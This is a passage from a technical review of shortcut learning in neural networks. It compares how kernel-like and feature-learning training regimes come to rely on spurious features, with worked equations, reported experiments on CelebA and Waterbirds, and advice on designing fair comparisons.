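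The spurious feature also remained in the network after the core feature had been learned, unless the correlation was weak. The logistic loss helps explain why. Write γ_c for the core feature's contribution to the margin and γ_s for the spurious feature's, so that the margin is γ_c + γ_s on the majority group and γ_c − γ_s on the minority group. When γ_c = 0, the loss is lowest at γ_s = log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.2 for λ = 0.1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best γ_s falls to half this value, or 1.1, as γ_c grows without limit, and not to zero as Qiu and colleagues write. The spurious feature stops causing errors because γ_s becomes small relative to γ_c, but minimising the loss does not remove it. With λ = 0.4, the best γ_s is only 0.4 even when γ_c = 0, and in the experiments at about that level the network gradually lost the spurious feature.

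LaBonte and Muthukumar's work puts some of these findings on a firmer footing than others:

| Finding | Status for the XOR model |
|---|---|
| A simpler spurious feature delays the core feature | Proved for a linear spurious feature when λ shrinks faster than 1/log d |
| Learning may not split into a spurious phase and a core phase | The proof implies some overlap at the very start; for constant λ, only simulations show it |
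| The spurious feature remains after the network learns the core feature | Simulated only |
| Separate units learn the two features | Simulated only |

The first result covers only one pair of features, so it doesn't prove that the delay generally grows as the spurious feature gets simpler.

Whether the phases overlap matters for methods that try to find the minority group automatically. One such method, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, assumes that the examples it gets wrong belong to the minority group, and gives them more weight in a second run. This works only if the first network has learned the shortcut but not yet the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar's early phases give a minimum training time before this condition can hold. In Qiu and colleagues' harder staircase task, it never held, because the network learned parts of both features together. No matter when the first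 run stopped, the examples these methods picked out did not match the true minority group well.

### Retraining only the last layer

If separate units encode the two features, we should be able to remove the shortcut by changing only the output weights. Last-layer retraining does this by keeping the hidden layers fixed and fitting a new output layer, usually on examples held out from the first stage of training.

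In the task based on products, Qiu and colleagues measured an average output weight of 1.53 for core units and 0.97 for spurious units before retraining. After retraining on data in which the spurious feature was uninformative, the averages fell to 0.57 and 0.01, so the network had almost stopped using the spurious units.

Retraining cannot fix a core feature that the hidden layer has learned badly. In the harder staircase task, retraining raised the correlation between the network's answers and the core feature only from 0.56 to 0.62, compared with 0.76 for a network trained without the spurious correlation.

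Qiu and colleagues also reported a benefit from retraining on the original, biased data, which lowered the averages to 0.57 for core units and 0.16 for spurious ones. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether this benefit holds more generally, using two image and two text datasets and varying the ratio of minority to majority examples in both stages. Retraining clearly improved accuracy on the worst-performing group only when the held-out data was better balanced across groups than the original training data.

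The two results may be compatible, because Qiu and colleagues strongly penalised the absolute size of the output weights when they retrained on biased data. That penalty alone could have removed the weaker spurious units. Without such a penalty, the benefit seems to come mostly from a larger share of counterexamples.

Hill and colleagues initially expected to find that retraining helps because gradient descent moves the new output layer towards the maximum-margin solution. But the output layer was still far from that solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and a group's smallest margin was a poor predictor of its test accuracy.

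### Why longer training doesn't fix CD-3

In the XOR model, the network eventually learns the core feature because of the minority examples. As λ approaches zero, so does R, and the crossing time grows without limit. CD-3 corresponds to λ = 0, because no training example contradicts the majority vote.

The context cue alone does not give a suitable λ for CD-3, because the network can correct the cue's errors without learning the context rule. The majority vote corrects all of them. In the XOR model, x₁ and x₂ are useless individually, so only XOR can correct the errors on the minority group. The cue is wrong on a third of the CD-3 training examples, so a λ based on it alone would wrongly suggest a weak shortcut and a quick recovery.

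Once the network has learned the vote, all its training margins are positive. Further training only makes them larger and provides no signal in favour of the context rule.

CD-1 and CD-2 do contain counterexamples to the vote, so the error on these counterexamples remains until the network learns the context rule or memorises them. Memorisation is possible because Lippl and Stachenfeld trained on a fixed set of inputs. An experiment that includes a few inputs from the held-out block at low frequency would need to vary the training time as well as the frequency. In the single-unit model, making counterexamples ten times rarer lengthens the delay about five- to sevenfold, so a network that still follows the vote after a fixed number of steps might only need more training.

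## Do kernel-like networks rely on spurious features less?

In LaBonte and Muthukumar's XOR model, the spurious weights dominate because they grow faster than the core weights during feature learning. A network with a fixed kernel doesn't go through this process, but its kernel makes some features easier to use than others before training starts, and the easier ones may be spurious.

### Available features and predictive features

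*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's predictivity (how often it indicates the right label in training) from its availability (how easily a network can extract it from the input). The researchers use artificial data to vary the two separately.

Each example has two hidden values, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. Each follows a normal distribution with variance 1, centred on μ for one class and −μ for the other, so a larger μ makes a feature more predictive. The researchers multiplied each value by an amplification factor, placed it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional space, and added the two resulting vectors to get the input. Amplification makes a feature more available without changing how well it predicts the label.

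The core feature's sign matched the label on 90% of examples. The shortcut was never more predictive than the core feature, but it was amplified up to 64 times as much. Because the two features were correlated within each class, even an ideal classifier would rely on both to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best linear classifier did, on a scale from −1 to 1.

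The standard network had eight layers of 128 ReLUs and was trained on 3,200 examples with squared error. It favoured the more available feature when both features were equally predictive. When the shortcut was amplified enough, the network favoured it even though the core feature was more predictive. The bias reached 0.53 in one example. Deeper networks were more biased, and linear networks had almost no bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLUs was enough to create one.

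Image experiments with a ResNet-18 gave similar results. Each image contained a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two values, and the network relied more on the larger shape. It still did so when the larger shape was four times the size of the other but somewhat less predictive. In photographs of birds, shrinking the background or removing its colour made networks rely more on the bird.

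These experiments did not vary the training regime. The link to kernel-like networks comes from the theory in the same paper.

### What the kernel theory explains

The theory breaks a kernel's predictions into eigenfunctions, which are patterns of outputs that the kernel only rescales, each by a factor called its eigenvalue. Hermann and colleagues used the kernel of a wide one-hidden-layer ReLU network in which only the output weights are trained. They approximated this kernel with a quadratic function and assumed that each class varies very little around its mean.

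They then rescaled one feature, changed the weights of the eigenfunctions accordingly, and compared the new predictor with the old one. The measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between the two functions. The sensitivity ζᵢ is a derivative of this similarity with respect to the scale of feature i. For the ReLU kernel, the first eight derivatives are the same size for both features, and the ninth gives

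|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) / (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹,

where aᵢ is the amplification of feature i. The kernel is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product aμ. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to μ = 1.28 and one of 85% to μ = 1.04, so the less predictive feature wins once its amplification is more than 1.24 times that of the other.

The formula gives the direction of the effect, but the effect is very weak. If two features start out equal and one doubles in scale, the similarity falls by only about two parts in ten million. Under the assumptions Hermann and colleagues make, a linear kernel has only one eigenfunction, so changing its weight can never move the similarity from exactly 1. They conclude that linear networks are unbiased, but that eigenfunction weights each hidden value by a²μ, so doubling a feature's amplification quadruples its influence.

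A simpler explanation is that the linear networks were nearly unbiased because they had enough data and training to undo the amplification. A linear model can offset a tenfold amplification with a weight one-tenth the size, so the least-squares fit makes the same predictions whatever the scale of the features.

### Shortcuts as the directions a kernel learns first

Availability also affects how fast a kernel-like network learns. With squared error and a fixed kernel, gradient flow shrinks the error along each eigenvector of the kernel matrix separately:

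error along direction i at time t = initial error × exp(−ηλᵢt),

where η is the learning rate and λᵢ is the eigenvalue. If one direction has ten times the eigenvalue of another, 63% of the error along the slower direction remains when only 1% is left along the faster one.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that shortcuts tend to lie along the fast directions. Their proofs cover linear networks on data that form clusters. The examples on which the shortcut agrees with the label form large clusters, and the counterexamples form small ones. A direction's eigenvalue is the average variance within clusters plus a term that grows with the size of the clusters in that direction and with their distance from the origin. The network therefore learns to classify the large clusters first.

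The large clusters can still dominate after training has converged. If the cluster centres are at right angles to one another, squared error gives the direction of cluster k a weight of size

wₖ = πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (s + πₖ‖μₖ‖²),

where πₖ is the cluster's share of the data, μₖ is its centre and s is the average variance within clusters. Suppose that every centre is at distance 1 from the origin and compare a cluster with 45% of the data to one with 5%. Without any variance, both get a weight of 1. The weights are 0.82 and 0.33 for s = 0.1, and 0.31 and 0.05 for s = 1.

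This formula describes the best linear function for the whole data distribution, so it doesn't depend on how the network learns that function. As Lim and colleagues point out, it also applies outside the kernel-like regime. A linear network trained to convergence on enough data therefore relies on the shortcut equally in either regime.

The formula also helps explain why squared error does not always remove a shortcut. Earlier researchers had blamed shortcut learning on the logistic loss's tendency to maximise margins. Lim and colleagues proved that a linear network trained with the logistic loss and a strong penalty on large outputs learns the same relative weights as one trained with squared error, and those weights still favour the large clusters. In CD-3, by contrast, kernels that take the shortcut under the logistic loss give the right answers when they fit the labels exactly. The difference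 may come from variance within clusters, which CD-3 lacks because every input is an exact combination of components.

Lim and colleagues have experiments on ReLU networks but no proof. In a two-layer convolutional network, the features with the largest eigenvalues focused on the background in bird photographs and on the edges of the face in a hair-colour task. A small fully connected network trained on four clusters of points in a plane reproduced the effect of variance.

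They also tested a ResNet-18, pretrained on other images, on Waterbirds and on CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities' faces. They defined a shortcut label for each dataset and found that it aligned more closely than the true label with the large-eigenvalue directions of the network's NTK. Because they chose the shortcut labels by inspecting the network's test predictions, the predictions were bound to match those labels well, but the higher alignment is a separate finding. However, it concerns the kernel of a network in training and does not compare regimes.

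### Random features can act like a weight penalty

A fixed random hidden layer can make a network rely on a spurious feature that a linear model would ignore. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) studies regression where a core feature determines the target and a spurious feature is correlated with the core one. Ordinary linear regression gives the spurious feature no weight on average, but adding a penalty on squared weights makes its average weight nonzero.

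For example, suppose the target equals the core feature, and the spurious feature has the same variance as the core feature and a correlation of 0.8 with it. Without a penalty, the core feature gets a weight of 1 and the spurious one gets 0. If we add 0.1 times the sum of squared weights to the mean squared error, the weights become 0.81 and 0.14, because splitting the prediction between two correlated features reduces the sum of squares. Tripling the scale of the spurious feature raises its contribution per standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.17.

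A model with many random features behaves like linear regression with such a penalty, even if the experimenter adds none, so it relies on the spurious feature. As with the memorisation leak, a fixed nonlinear representation distorts a relationship that a plain linear model would learn correctly.

### A direct comparison on photographs

None of this shows whether feature learning would do better or worse on the same data. *Lazy vs hasty* (George, Lajoie and Baratin, 2022) compared the two regimes by multiplying the change in a network's output since the start of training by a constant α, and dividing the learning rate by α² to compensate. Training is nearly linear at α = 100 and ordinary at α = 1, and features change more than usual at α = 0.5. All three runs started from the same weights.

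The CelebA experiment used 20,000 photographs to train a ResNet-18 to recognise blond hair, which is spuriously correlated with gender because 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men. The Waterbirds experiment used 4,795 photographs and started from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large image dataset.

Early in training, the kernel-like run was more accurate on balanced test sets, where the spurious feature did not help. When the runs were equally accurate on examples that fit the spurious correlation, the kernel-like run did better on those that didn't. Later, all three runs reached similar test accuracy, though the feature-learning runs were slightly more accurate on Waterbirds. Kernel-like training therefore delayed reliance on the spurious feature but had no clear benefit by the end.

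George and colleagues found the same preference for easy examples in settings without a spurious feature. In one, they gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels. Networks in both regimes learned the correctly labelled images first, but the feature-learning network memorised the wrong labels later and reached a lower test loss. Learning easy examples first helps when the hard ones are mislabelled but hurts when they are counterexamples to a shortcut.

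The Waterbirds network was already trained on ImageNet, so its kernel reflects features from that earlier training. The α = 100 run therefore shows what happens when a network stops changing its features, which may differ from what happens when it has never learned any.

### Which shortcuts does each regime learn first?

George and colleagues also solved a simple model in which each direction in the data has one weight, and the output depends on the square of that weight. If all the weights start equal and small, the learning speeds are roughly as follows:

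- In the linearised model, the speed is proportional to a², where a is the size of the input's variation along the direction.
- In the full model, which learns features, the speed is proportional to a × r, where r is the direction's correlation with the label.

In the full model, the head start also compounds when the initial weights are small, as in Saxe and colleagues' race between pathways. Both versions eventually reach the same solution.

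These speeds suggest that neither regime is always safer. If the shortcut and the core feature vary equally but the shortcut has three times the correlation with the label, the linearised model learns both at the same speed, while the full model learns the shortcut three times as fast. If the shortcut instead has twice the core feature's standard deviation and a third of its correlation with the label, the linearised model learns the shortcut four times as fast as the core feature, while the full model learns the core feature 1.5 times as fast as the shortcut.

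So a kernel-like network should be slower than a feature-learning one to adopt a shortcut that is inconspicuous but highly predictive, and may be quicker to adopt one that is conspicuous but only weakly predictive. This prediction comes from a model that is linear in its inputs, so it doesn't cover features like XOR.

### Both regimes can ignore most of the input

*Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) examines a different sign of shortcut learning, which it calls simplicity bias. A network has this bias if its answers depend on only a few directions in the input, even though another network could classify accurately from the remaining directions.

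Their theorem for feature learning covers a broad family of datasets in which one coordinate separates the classes linearly and others separate them only nonlinearly. Under the conditions of Chizat and Bach's maximum-margin result, a very wide ReLU network converges to a function of the linear coordinate alone. Their theorem for the kernel-like regime covers only one dataset. On that dataset, swapping every coordinate except the linear one with those of another example never changes the predicted class, although it can change the size of the output.

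They then trained one-hidden-layer networks with 100 ReLUs on features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50. For each network, they found a few important directions, kept an image's features along those directions and replaced the rest with those of another image. The table lists the number of directions, then the accuracy before and after the swap. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and each MNIST-CIFAR image combines a digit with a photograph.

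| Dataset | Feature-learning: directions, accuracy | Kernel-like: directions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1, 93.1% → 89.9% | 1, 92.8% → 90.1% |
| Imagenette, ten classes | 10, 79.5% → 75.9% | 15, 80.0% → 68.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3, 91.9% → 91.5% | 6, 90.5% → 89.7% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | 1, 99.7% → 94.2% | 2, 99.7% → 99.5% |

Networks in both regimes left most of the 2,048 input features unused, and new networks trained only on the remaining directions still reached high accuracy. The kernel-like networks seem to have used somewhat more directions, but the researchers found the directions differently in each regime. For feature-learning networks, they took the strongest directions of the first-layer weights, which had become concentrated in fewer directions during training. The weights of the kernel-like networks did not concentrate in this way, so the researchers searched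 for directions that preserved the predictions.

A network that uses few directions also doesn't necessarily rely on a spurious feature. Three directions in the Waterbirds features could describe the bird, the background or some of each, and the swap doesn't show which. The experiment shows that a narrow set of features can determine a kernel-like network's answers even when its weights show no sign of it.

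### Does feature learning amplify spurious features?

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose a mechanism by which feature learning would strengthen a shortcut. They compare two matrices. One is WᵀW, where W holds the weights of a layer, and it shows which directions of the layer's input the weights emphasise. The other is the average gradient outer product,

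(1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ,

where the gradient is now with respect to the layer's input instead of the weights. It shows which directions affect the output most. The proposal is that the two matrices are proportional throughout training. The researchers proved this only in special cases, but across 121 classification tasks the median correlation between the matrices was above 0.85.

If the output is twice as sensitive to one input feature as to another, the first feature's diagonal entry in the matrix is four times as large. A network that already relies on a shortcut would therefore learn to emphasise it further. In one experiment, a network trained to detect lipstick was 90.8% accurate. Replacing everyone's lips with those of one person lowered its accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, but doing the same with the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points.

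That example has no kernel-like network for comparison, but another experiment does. The researchers trained models on 500 photographs of aeroplanes and 53 of trucks, each with a small star in the corner whose colour revealed the class. A feature-learning network first reached nearly 100% training accuracy but only about 80% test accuracy. With further training, it came to emphasise the star, and its test accuracy rose to 99.4%.

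A fixed kernel also fitted the training data perfectly but scored only 55.8% on the test images. The researchers then repeatedly reweighted the pixels using the average gradient outer product and refitted the model, which raised its accuracy to 100%. The test images had the same informative stars as the training images, so higher accuracy here means more reliance on the star.

This supports the claim when the shortcut is small and perfectly predictive, the kind George and colleagues' model suggests a kernel-like network would make little use of. If the stars in the test images had indicated the wrong class, the feature-learning model would probably have failed badly. But the fixed kernel scored close to chance on a balanced test set, so it had learned little about aeroplanes and trucks either.

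The mechanism amplifies the features the current predictor uses, spurious or not. If counterexamples make the output more sensitive to the core feature, the same process should strengthen that feature instead. A fixed kernel can't amplify features this way, but it also can't correct an unhelpful initial weighting. In the context-dependence task, for example, a kernel in which pairs of components have low salience relies on the context shortcut, and training can't raise their salience.

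### What a fair comparison has to hold fixed

The cleanest way to compare the regimes is George and colleagues' method, which keeps the data, architecture and starting weights the same and changes only the output multiplier. Comparing a linear network with a ReLU network, or a standard kernel with a deep network, changes which functions the model can represent as well as the regime. The experimenter also needs to check that the network's kernel stays nearly constant in the kernel-like run and changes in the feature-learning run.

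The two networks should be compared at the same training loss. On CIFAR-10, the kernel-like network learned more slowly, so George and colleagues trained it for 1,000 epochs and the feature-learning network for 200. Stopping both after 200 epochs would have compared a partly trained network with a finished one. Matching the average loss is not quite enough, because most examples fit the spurious correlation and so dominate the average. It helps to match accuracy on those examples too. It also helps to report results both during training and at convergence, since the early difference on CelebA and Waterbirds later disappeared.

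The optimiser can matter as much as the regime. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks from small initial weights on clustered data with two useful features. Gradient descent produced a linear boundary based on one feature, while Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, produced a bent boundary that used both. Adam also did better than stochastic gradient descent on six benchmarks with spurious features. An experimenter who used Adam in one regime and gradient descent in the other could easily mistake the optimiser's effect for an effect of the regime.

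Learning rates are harder to equalise. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) reports that larger learning rates make networks more robust to spurious features, including on CelebA and Waterbirds. But changing α requires changing the learning rate. George and colleagues' correction keeps steps in the network's output about the same size but makes steps in the weights α times smaller. No single setting is neutral, so the best option is to tune each regime separately, with the same number of trials and the same selection criterion. Choosing one network by its average accuracy and the other by its accuracy on counterexamples would favour the second.

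The planted-star experiment suggests one more control, since a kernel-like network may seem to rely less on a spurious feature only because it has learned less overall. An experimenter could train both networks on a version of the data in which the spurious feature is uninformative, to see how well each learns the core feature, and then measure how much accuracy each loses when the spurious correlation is present in training.
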